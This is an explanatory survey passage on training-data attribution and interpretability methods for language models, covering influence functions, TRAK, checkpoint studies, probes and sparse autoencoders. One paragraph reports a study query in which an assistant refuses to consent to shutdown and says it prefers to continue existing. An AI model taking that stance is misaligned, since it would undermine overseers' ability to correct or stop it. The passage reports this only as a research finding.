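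Koh and Liang's hospital example shows how the method can reveal what is hard to see in a model's weights. They trained a logistic regression model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted, after removing all but four of the young children from the training set. Three of those four had been readmitted, and the model misjudged many other children. The coefficient for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 input features had larger ones. But when they picked a misjudged child and scored each training patient's influence on that prediction, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients.

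Influence proved harder to estimate in deep networks. In 2020, Samyadeep Basu and others compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining and called the estimates "fragile" and often "erroneous". Bae, Ng and colleagues recount in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) that accuracy depended heavily on the network's width and depth, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), how the inverse Hessian was approximated and the choice of test example.

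Bae and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement and split it into five parts. Three of them dominated in every task they tried, from regression to language modelling:

- An influence function starts from the finished weights, while retraining starts from random ones and may settle in a different minimum.
- To make the Hessian invertible, analysts add a damping term, which in effect penalises movement away from the finished weights.
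- Developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum, so training again for longer changes the weights whether or not anyone removed an example.

The errors from the linear approximation and from solving the equations inexactly were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It describes what would happen to the trained model if it did worse on this one example while its other predictions and its weights stayed as close as possible to what they were.

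This keeps the method useful for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, but limits what an analyst may conclude from a high score. The score is evidence that the finished model is sensitive to a page. It does not establish that the model would never have made the false claim if the page had been missing from the start. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) also finds that estimates of this sensitivity predict the effect of fine-tuning on slightly reweighted data for only a limited period, after which they become less accurate.

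Better approximations also cannot stop attribution results from depending on the order of the training data. Karthikeyan and Søgaard reported this instability in 2021 for several attribution methods, including influence functions, and found that the starting weights and batch size matter too. Leave-one-out retraining has the same weakness, because two runs with different seeds may differ by more than the effect of removing one page. An analyst can average over several seeds, but the average describes what the training procedure tends to produce and may be wrong about the one model that people are using.

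### Reaching large language models

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied the method to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. The largest model that anyone had previously studied this way had 300 million. The increase depended on an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which works roughly as follows:

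1. Replace the Hessian with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which never has negative curvature, and add damping so that it can be inverted.
2. Treat the layers as independent, so that each has its own smaller matrix.
3. Approximate each layer's matrix as a product of two much smaller ones, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs.
4. Keep the principal directions of that product, but measure the curvature along each direction again from data.

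For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix would have a trillion entries, while EK-FAC stores about three million numbers. Fitting them takes a lot of compute, but the analyst does it only once per model. Each new question about the model's behaviour then takes only a few matrix multiplications.

The formula needs a gradient for every candidate passage, and calculating gradients for a whole training corpus costs as much as training the model did, which for the leading models of 2023 meant millions of dollars. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways round this. One was to keep only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question, which takes little compute but misses any passage that influenced the model without resembling the output. The other was to compress the gradients of many questions, hold them in memory and compare each training gradient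 with all of them at once. This let them scan at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, but that was only a fraction of the corpus, and they accept that they probably missed more influential passages.

In one of their questions, an assistant was asked to consent to being shut down and replied that it would prefer to continue existing. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top passages shared words with this reply but little else. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America, another about a coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, asks its crew why they have to leave. The larger model seems to have drawn on a theme rather than phrases, and a word search would have missed the connection.

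Influence was also spread across many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages carried between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. An influence of 1 would mean that one extra copy of a passage multiplied the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. None of the scanned passages exceeded that level for the eight questions whose scores Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model. An analyst tracing a reply back to training data should expect to find many passages that each contributed a little.

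These findings depend on the accuracy of the estimates behind them. Grosse and colleagues validated EK-FAC against the PBRF, not against retraining, using small networks and the 810-million-parameter model. In these tests, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the older iterative method, and orders of magnitude faster when there were several questions to answer. Its accuracy at 52 billion parameters is extrapolated. Grosse and colleagues also warn that the method probably misses large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of a complex circuit, which are among the changes an analyst would most like to explain.

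The calculations covered only pretraining, so they concern how the model became able to produce a reply, not why a fine-tuned assistant gave that one. They also left out the attention weights. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) gives some idea of the effect of that omission. On a tiny language model with about 1.6 million parameters in its main layers, leaving out attention lowered the accuracy score from 0.612 to 0.523.

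### TRAK and methods that follow training

TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues proposed, treats the trained network's output as a linear function of its weights near their final values. It represents each example by the gradient of the model's output on that example, which is a list of numbers. TRAK compresses these lists with a random projection, then applies a formula long known to work well for estimating leave-one-out effects in logistic regression. The formula contains the same kind of leverage correction as the worked example above. TRAK combines results from several separately trained models to reduce the effect of chance.

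Park and colleagues also defined a test that has become a common way to compare methods. The tester draws random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, trains a model on each and records its behaviour. The attribution method predicts the behaviour for a subset by adding up the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two:

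$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(\hat\theta(S_j))\big\}_j,\; \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\big\}_j\Big).$$

A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly, while a score near 0 means it has no predictive value. On a small image classifier and the language model BERT-base, TRAK could be as effective as datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. Influence functions did much worse on the same test.

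The largest language model in the TRAK paper had 300 million parameters. Using TRAK on larger models is difficult because it needs several trained copies of the model, and checking its score requires training another 100 to 500. Both steps take little compute for a small image classifier, but for a large language model, the check requires the repeated retraining that attribution was meant to avoid.

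Other methods use the steps taken during training, not just the final weights. When the training program takes a step of size $\eta$ on example $z$, the weights change by $-\eta \nabla L(z, \theta)$, so the behaviour $f(\theta)$ changes by about $-\eta\, \nabla f(\theta)^\top \nabla L(z, \theta)$. Adding up these changes over every step that used $z$ estimates the example's effect without assuming that training reached a minimum. The simplest versions compute the sum at a few saved checkpoints, but they ignore how later steps amplify or undo earlier ones.

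SOURCE (2024) and MAGIC (2025) take those later steps into account. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) write in *Under the Influence* that both methods promise closer agreement with leave-one-out retraining but are hard to scale to many questions, so they excluded both from their comparison. These methods also depend on training records that a developer may not have kept.

Recent work has clearly reduced the computation that attribution requires, but the accuracy of the results is less settled. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, briefly train the model towards and away from its own output, then measure how much the loss on each training passage changes. This is reasonable because, to a first approximation, the influence formula gives the same result when the output and the training passage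 swap places. They report better results than earlier methods on models with known training data. The software library *dattri-LLM* (2026) computes existing attribution scores 3.2 times faster, on average, than the fastest alternatives, but does not make the scores more accurate.

### Influence compared with matching text

The alternative to this calculation is to search the training data for text that resembles the output. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025 for its fully open OLMo models, does this within seconds across trillions of tokens. It finds long stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. It needs no gradients, and a user can check every match by reading it.

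A match proves that the text was in the training set, but not that it influenced the output. The model might have produced the same sentence after training only on paraphrases. A search for exact wording will also miss influential text that is worded differently, such as the novel about Hal.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on GPT-2-type models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They also trained matching models on the same data with certain sentences removed, such as every sentence containing a particular grammatical construction. If the full model had learned the construction and the filtered model had not, the removed sentences were evidently responsible, so a good attribution method should rank them highly.

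Among the ten top-ranked sentences, up to 86% were of the right kind for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% were for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For facts, such as which country a city is the capital of, the best figures were 35% for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. BM25, a standard word-matching method, found the reflexive pronouns every time, equalled the best influence method on one other construction and did worse on the rest. The version of influence functions closest to EK-FAC was the most consistent of the three tested, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest.

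Some of the apparent errors may be real influences. For "the boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" lacks the construction but could still help a model learn it. Other errors are harder to defend, such as those for the Wikipedia model, where 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored highly partly because they were short.

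The experiment also shows why text that matches a model's output is a poor guide to what caused it. The Wikipedia model correctly reproduced roughly 660 of the facts that its training data supported. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both halves of each fact, and many that mentioned only one, but the retrained model failed on only 261 of them. The filter may have missed some wordings, and related text may have made some answers predictable. In either case, a search tool would have returned sentences that were not necessary for the model to reproduce the fact.

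Earlier studies that Sindlinger and colleagues review also had poor results in tracing facts. One applied EK-FAC to models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and found that documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. Another found that BM25 was better than an influence method at retrieving passages that state a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues' own experiment used small models and a single seed, so its percentages may not carry over to larger models. Unlike most earlier tests, though, it used retraining to confirm which data mattered.

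For the drug claim, an analyst might begin with a text search, because it takes little compute and shows how many copies of the claim the data contains. Influence scores can then rank a wider set of passages, including some that share no wording with the claim. To support a causal conclusion, the analyst needs to remove the top-ranked passages as a group, retrain a smaller model and see whether the claim disappears. The analyst should compare the result with that of removing a random group of the same size, and repeat both tests with several seeds.

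### When the training data is unavailable

An analyst without access to the training data can still look for signs that it included a particular text. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) lists data extraction as one way to do this. If a model continues an obscure page word for word for several paragraphs, it almost certainly trained on that page or a copy. Failure to reproduce a page proves little, because models learn from far more text than they can reproduce.

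An analyst with the weights can also apply the influence formula to text that was never in the training set. With $\varepsilon = +1/n$ instead of $-1/n$, the formula estimates the effect of adding a passage, so the analyst can estimate how much one more copy of a suspect web page would raise the probability of the false claim. Fitting EK-FAC requires text similar to the training data, but a public web corpus may be close enough. A high score would show that the page is the kind of text that could have led the model to make the claim, but it would not show that the developer trained on that page.

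The analyst can use a fully open model as a stand-in for the closed one, training or fine-tuning it with and without the suspect pages to see whether it learns the claim. The closed model may still have learned the claim in some other way. A developer willing to cooperate can search its own data and report how many documents contain the claim without releasing any of them.

Some products also look up documents while answering, so the claim may come from a retrieved page rather than the weights. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) distinguishes attribution through retrieval, where the system keeps an exact link to its source, from inferring a source afterwards, which may be impossible when the data is proprietary. An analyst should therefore turn retrieval off, or find out whether it was on, before attributing the claim to the training data.

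## Using records of the training process

An analyst needs records from the training process to find out when a model learned something, or whether it would have learned it the same way from a different random start. The training data does not contain this information, and developers rarely publish the records.

### What a training record contains

Checkpoints are the most useful part of the record because an analyst can run each one like a finished model. The data order lists which examples went into which batch, and the seed fixes the random choices, including the starting weights. The optimiser is the rule that decides how far to move each weight. The optimiser state for Adam, a widely used optimiser, includes two running averages for every weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. An analyst can study a checkpoint without these averages, but cannot resume training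 from it exactly as the developer would have.

Most commercial models also go through post-training, in which the developer fine-tunes the model on example conversations and then rewards it for good answers. The model learns partly from its own answers, so a full record has to include them and their scores.

EleutherAI designed its Pythia models for this kind of study. According to *Pythia* (2023), every model in the family was trained on the same data in the same order, and a user can match each checkpoint to the exact data used up to that point. Other developers kept or released fewer checkpoints. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that some models in the BLOOM family had only three partly trained checkpoints and that the Cerebras-GPT models had none. A published record can also be wrong. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves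 out the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model because its checkpoints may not match the stated data order.

Storage costs do not explain why so few checkpoints are public. The estimate below is for a model with 7 billion parameters and 154 uncompressed checkpoints, the number Pythia provides for each run. It assumes that analysis needs 2 bytes per weight and that resuming training needs 12, made up of a more precise 4-byte copy of the weight and 4 bytes for each of the two running averages.

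| What the developer keeps | One checkpoint | 154 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | 14 GB | 2.2 TB |
| Weights and optimiser state | 84 GB | 12.9 TB |

At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing the two archives would cost about $43 and $259 a month. For a model with a trillion parameters, storage would cost about $6,200 and $37,000 a month, which is little for a company that can afford to train one. Analysing the checkpoints costs more, because running an experiment on all 154 takes 154 times the computation of running it on one. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization* used only seven checkpoints for most of its experiments.

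### Dating a circuit: induction heads

The best-known use of checkpoints is the study of induction heads, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared and the current word is "Mrs", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token into the next position. The induction head can then attend to the position after the earlier "Mrs" and increase the probability of the token there.

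In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) followed the growth of induction heads in 34 language models. They identified these heads by running each model on a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence, so that knowledge of ordinary text would not help the model predict the tokens. They also measured in-context learning, meaning how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text, by comparing its loss on the 500th token with its loss on the 50th.

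Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats (units of natural logarithm) to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the model gave the correct 500th token roughly 1.5 times the probability it gave the correct 50th. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the overall training loss showed a visible bump. Models with only one layer cannot form the two-head circuit that induction heads require, and their loss difference did not rise abruptly.

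Two events that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. Attention heads find earlier positions by comparing lists of numbers called keys. The modified models could mix each position's key $k_j$ with the one before it:

$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $\alpha$ and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. This lets a single layer do what normally takes two. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models, and it appeared earlier in deeper ones. In small models made only of attention layers, disabling the induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.

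The evidence is weaker for large models because Olsson and colleagues examined them at only about 15 points in training and did not disable any attention heads. They also acknowledge that the mechanism may change later in training even if the score stays the same.

The spacing of checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date such a change. Each Pythia training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens runs from roughly step 1,190 to step 2,380. Pythia's checkpoints are closely spaced up to step 512, but from step 1,000 onwards they are 1,000 steps apart, so only the one at step 2,000 falls inside the window. An analyst could tell that induction heads formed around then, but not which of two changes a few hundred steps apart came first.

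Earlier checkpoints can also reveal mechanisms that a finished model no longer uses. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes small models in which, after training, cutting the direct link between the first layer's heads and the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, to 99.98%. Making the same cut at earlier checkpoints showed that the heads had helped through this link earlier in training.

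### What changes with the seed

A single training run cannot show whether a finding is due to the architecture and data or to the random starting weights. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) therefore trained five Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each. Each new run used different starting weights and a different data order. Including the originals, this gave 50 runs.

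Models of the same size reached similar accuracy. They began to give non-random answers at around step 1,000 and had learned most of what they would learn about grammar and word meaning by around step 10,000. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) also finds that models of different sizes tend to develop an ability after training on the same number of tokens.

Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It settled at about 0.5. On a question with four options and 25% agreement by chance, two models with similar scores would give the same answer only about 62% of the time. An explanation of one model's answer to a particular question may therefore not apply to a model trained with a different seed.

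Two of the 50 runs had sudden jumps in loss and poor final accuracy. Both trained models with 410 million parameters, the largest size in the study, so models much larger than that may not be as consistent.

Copies of a model can develop the same mechanism at a similar point in training but in different layers. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines how nine copies of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model use context to interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In every copy, attention to the word that clarifies the meaning grew fastest between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. But the head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half of the copies and in layer 4 in the others.

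In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads more systematically, training 50 copies of most of their model designs. They matched each head with the most similar one in the same layer of another copy, scoring similarity by which tokens the two heads attended to. Middle layers were generally the least stable. In one eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth.

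The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads. However, Bali and colleagues compared it using a different measure, which ignores rotations, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. Their results still suggest that a claim about what a particular middle-layer head does is established only for the model studied until someone has checked others. A claim about what information the model carries at that depth is more likely to hold for other seeds.

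### The case for studying training

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that a science of AI has to study how models develop. The title borrows a film-making phrase for correcting mistakes after shooting. OpenAI made a similar fix after training its image generator DALL-E 2, which mostly produced white men for prompts like "CEO". The company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but didn't remove the model's bias.

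They make a similar complaint about interpretability research. Finding a circuit in a finished model may explain what the model computes, but not why it developed that circuit or whether another training run would have produced it. They propose judging progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, intervene when training is going wrong, and eventually design a training procedure that reliably produces the property they want.

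A model's training history can correct an interpretation of the finished model. For example, some neurons respond to only one class of input, so they seemed like a promising way to understand a network. Later research found that these neurons harm performance and are left over from early training. An analyst who saw only the finished network might have treated them as central to how it worked.

Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders can produce plausible interpretations of a network with random weights. Comparing a trained model with its untrained starting point is therefore a good test of whether an interpretation reflects anything the model learned. The test doesn't require the developer's records, because anyone who knows the architecture and how the developer set the initial weights can create a similar untrained network.

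The argument is less convincing as a claim about all interpretation, because explaining how a mechanism works does not always require training records, though explaining its origin does. Researchers worked out the modular-addition network's method by studying the finished network, and an analyst can test what a head does now by disabling it, without knowing its history. Training history can even be misleading, because Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that language models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised it. Knowing when those heads formed therefore does not show that the finished model still depends on them.

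Prediction is also at an early stage. Scaling laws forecast a model's overall loss reasonably well from its size and training budget, but other properties are harder to predict. Van der Wal and colleagues could identify their two failed runs from statistics of the weights, which showed signs of failure well before accuracy fell. But they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, and by then a developer would have paid for most of the run. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet predict, without training a large model, which specific passages it will memorise. For now, their paper is more useful as a research programme than as a guide for someone who has to interpret a model soon.

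### Whether complete records would be enough

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, are more pessimistic. By learning opacity they mean a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and of the patterns that result. They argue that this opacity would remain even with the code, data and settings all available, because neural network training resembles complex natural systems in three ways:

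- Training is sensitive to how the developer sets the initial weights. In one experiment they cite, a network trained successfully with one method of choosing random starting weights and failed with another.
- Training involves feedback. Each weight's next change depends on the current values of all the others, and then affects their later changes. Researchers therefore have no manageable formula for the path of the weights in a realistic network, and have to generalise from experiments.
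- Training is sensitive to the data and its order. In an experiment by Koh and Liang, an invisible change to one training image altered a classifier's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

They argue that removing these properties would fundamentally change how such systems learn. They conclude that some of the opacity "may be irreducible", and that trying to reduce it without building interpretable systems from the start might be a "pipe dream".

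The first item is weaker evidence than it looks because, as Stein and Raidl acknowledge, it concerns the method of choosing starting weights, not the particular values drawn. Changing the method is more like changing the design than changing the seed. When van der Wal and colleagues varied the seed and data order, 48 of 50 runs followed much the same course.

A more serious problem is the inference that if nobody can make a process less sensitive, nobody can understand it. Stein and Raidl's own example of sensitivity, a simple model of population growth, shows why this does not follow. The rule is $x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$. After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 gives about 0.530, while 0.52 gives about 0.996. Small errors quickly make the individual values unpredictable. Yet from almost any starting point between 0 and 1, the sequence spends a third of its time above 0.75 in the long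 run. This is because, if $x$ is written as $\sin^2\theta$, each step doubles the angle $\theta$. Over time the angle spreads evenly between 0° and 90°, and $\sin^2\theta$ exceeds 0.75 only above 60°.

Neural network training has regularities of this kind too, although few have been proved. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training a modified transformer on a simplified task moved its weights in at most 19 independent directions. They found that only three of these accounted for the formation of the induction head. The time the head took to form grew with the square of the input length, so for long inputs, doubling the length would make it take about four times as long.

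Developers may also be able to reduce the sensitivity itself. Bali and colleagues found that replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which handles the penalty on large weights differently, made attention heads in their deeper models more consistent between seeds and left the quality of predictions almost unchanged. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that reducing such sensitivity would fundamentally alter learning, unless "fundamentally" refers to something other than the model's performance.

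Stein and Raidl accept that a less detailed description of training may be promising, and they claim only that some opacity may be irreducible. They also define one kind of understanding as the ability to anticipate the general character of a result without calculating it exactly. By that standard, researchers already understand something about training if they can predict that a language model of ordinary design will probably form induction heads within its first few billion tokens.

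They may still be right about finer details. Suppose an analyst wants to know why the head that interprets "lamb" ended up in layer 3 of one Pythia model and layer 4 of another. With the seeds, data order and code, the analyst could repeat the training with altered starting weights until the head formed in a different layer. The explanation might be thousands of tiny numerical differences with no shorter description. Finding the head in either finished model would be much easier, since each model has only 24 heads to check.

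## Choosing the inputs on which a model is examined

An analyst needs data even to describe a finished model without asking where its behaviour came from. A description of a neuron or direction covers the model's behaviour only on the inputs the analyst ran, and may fail on others. More inputs are usually easy to get, but it is harder to know which ones matter. The analyst faces this problem whenever they search a corpus, label examples for a probe, pick a baseline for comparison or train a dictionary.

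### The corpus searched for examples

A common way to find out what a neuron responds to is to run a large corpus through the model and read the sentences that activate the neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this method can mislead. They studied the 768 numbers that the final layer of BERT, an early Google language model, produces to represent a whole sentence. Their 624,712 sentences came from four corpora: questions on the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

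The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed by corpus. In the Quora corpus, they were questions about what a song means. In the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. An analyst with only one of these corpora would have had a clear label for the neuron and no reason to doubt it.

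Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set held the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or a random sample. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were top-ranked or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions. They both found one in only 14% of the random samples, so they were not simply imagining patterns everywhere.

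That last figure is the strongest evidence against the method. A random direction is an arbitrary mixture of neurons, so there is no reason to expect it to represent a concept. If its top ten sentences usually share a theme, then a shared theme is weak evidence that a neuron represents a concept. Neurons also averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the arrangement of sentences in BERT's activation space. Each corpus occupies its own region, and sentences with similar meanings lie close together within it. Suppose each sentence had only two activations, and the analyst ranked sentences by the sum of the two. Suppose also that a corpus of questions had a cluster about songs near (4, 0), an encyclopedia had a cluster about battles near (0, 4), and all other sentences in both were near (1, 1). The top ten sentences would all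 be about songs in the first corpus and about battles in the second, even though the sum represents neither topic. Human error adds to the problem, as the most generous annotator found 1.6 patterns per set and the strictest found 0.56.

Some directions kept their meaning. In each corpus, for 23% to 30% of the pairings of a neuron with a word or word fragment, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% of pairings showed this pattern in all four corpora, which is still far more than chance would produce. The experiment covered one small model and included only an informal look at its earlier layers, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

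### The labelled examples used to train a probe

An analyst can avoid guessing at labels by starting with inputs in which people have already marked concepts, such as "dog" or "chair", and looking for the neurons or directions that correspond to each concept. The result depends on the labelled set.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two different sets of labelled photographs to explain the same model, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. With the ADE20k set, the concepts that best accounted for the classification "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With the Pascal set, they were plaything and road.

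A method for labelling individual neurons did no better, giving 60 of 123 neurons very different labels when the dataset changed. For example, it labelled one neuron "pool table" on ADE20k and "horse" on Pascal. The score for the label from the other dataset usually fell below the method's own threshold, which suggests that most of the differences were not due to polysemantic neurons responding to both concepts.

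Ramaswamy and colleagues also trained probes for 32 concepts on each set and compared the directions the probes learned. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average cosine was below 0.1, even though the probes recognised their concepts reasonably well. The directions probably differed because the two sets contain different mixtures of objects. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

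Two probes can give the same answers even when the cosine similarity between their directions is low. For example, if two neurons have equal activations on every labelled image, one probe may read the first neuron and another the second. The probes' directions are then perpendicular, but their answers can differ only on images where the two neurons' activations differ. Running each probe on the other's images would test more directly whether they disagree.

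Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing labelled images that resemble the model's training data. But researchers have mostly used whichever datasets came with labels, and an analyst without the training data can only guess whether the images resemble it. Ramaswamy and colleagues also recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn. One explanation of "bathroom" relied on toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This casts doubt on the idea that the model detects a toilet first and infers the bathroom from it. The evidence is indirect because the team used a different network's activations to measure how hard the concepts were to learn.

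Adding more labels does not solve the problem, because people struggle to keep track of them. In a study with 125 participants, people recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation used 8 concepts, but 57% when it used 32.

These experiments used images, but a probe for a language model could go wrong in the same way. In the earlier example of a probe for a user's politics, conservatives in the labelled conversations might mostly discuss tax, while liberals mostly discuss climate. The probe could then score well by detecting the topic.

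### The baseline for an attribution

Many attribution methods explain an output by measuring how it changes when the analyst replaces part of the input with a neutral value, called the baseline. Often no value is obviously neutral. In the toy network from the start, $h = \max(0,\, 2a - b)$ and $y = 3h + 1$, so the inputs $a = 3$, $b = 1$ give an output of 16. Replacing $b$ with 0 raises the output to 19, which suggests that $b$ had lowered it by 3. If $b$ is usually about 4, the analyst might instead use 4 as the baseline. The output then falls from 16 to 7, which suggests that $b$ had raised it by 9.

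Both calculations are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines. The choice of baseline also affects attribution scores for images. Replacing the dark pixels of a black cat with black changes almost nothing, so the cat's fur gets a low score for the classification "cat". An attribution score therefore means little unless the analyst states the baseline and can explain why a reader would want that comparison.

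### The text used to train a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from a model's activations on a particular body of text. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two dictionaries for the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both have 32,768 entries and were trained on 400 million tokens, one on the Pile, a general collection of text, and the other on conversations with chatbots. The table gives the share of activation variance that each dictionary explained, with the average number of active entries in brackets.

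| Text used for training | Tested on chat | Tested on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 81.2% (57) | 74.2% (71) |
| The Pile | 75.4% (75) | 80.8% (63) |

Each dictionary explained more, with fewer entries, on the kind of text it was trained on. The gap was wider for a direction that earlier research had linked to the model's refusal of harmful requests. A single entry from the chat dictionary approximated this direction at least as well as 32 entries from the Pile dictionary.

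The suspected cause is that harmful instructions are rare in the Pile. A dictionary is trained to reduce the average error, and an entry that reduces the squared error by 1 on one token in a million lowers the average by 0.000001. An entry that reduces it by only 0.01 on one token in a thousand lowers the average ten times as much. A dictionary of limited size will therefore tend to favour the common concept, even if the analyst needs the rare one.

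The experiment used one small model and trained only one dictionary per text and model version, so it is hard to tell how much the differences between individual entries came from the text and how much from the random seed. The reconstruction scores are more convincing because the advantage reversed when the test text changed.

Selecting different activations from the same text also changes the result. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared random selection with a method that picks activations far from those already chosen. Dictionaries trained on the random selection reconstructed the model's activations better, but in 79% of comparisons another language model could describe the entries from the more varied selection more accurately. Choosing a dictionary only by how readable its entries are would therefore usually have favoured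 the one with worse reconstruction.

### How much of a dictionary depends on the seed

Two training runs may learn different dictionaries even when they use the same text in the same order. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured the overlap. Entries have no fixed order, so an algorithm paired each entry in one dictionary with a unique partner in the other to maximize the average similarity. An autoencoder has one set of weights for detecting an entry and another for the direction that the entry adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose matched entries separately on each set and counted an entry as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

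By this standard, two dictionaries for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model shared 42% of their 32,768 entries. Two for Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries each, shared 30%. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the entries that appeared in only one run looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting when it was active. The closest match in the other run was almost unrelated to it. An entry can therefore have a good description even if a second run would not find it, and a single dictionary will miss some features that an analyst would find useful.

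Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and found that an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most entries recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues used a different model and a smaller dictionary, and compared only the directions that entries add to the reconstruction.

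Disabling unstable entries did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the experimenters disabled four times as many unstable entries as stable ones. Unstable entries also tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation. As a group, though, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Two runs may therefore represent the same information but divide it into entries differently. If so, an analyst can be more confident about the region than about any one entry in it.

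The text used to train a dictionary may also affect its stability. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Cho and others (2025), who argue that outside text can be partly unfamiliar to the model. Cho and others found that dictionaries were more consistent between seeds when trained on text the model had generated.

### Massive activations

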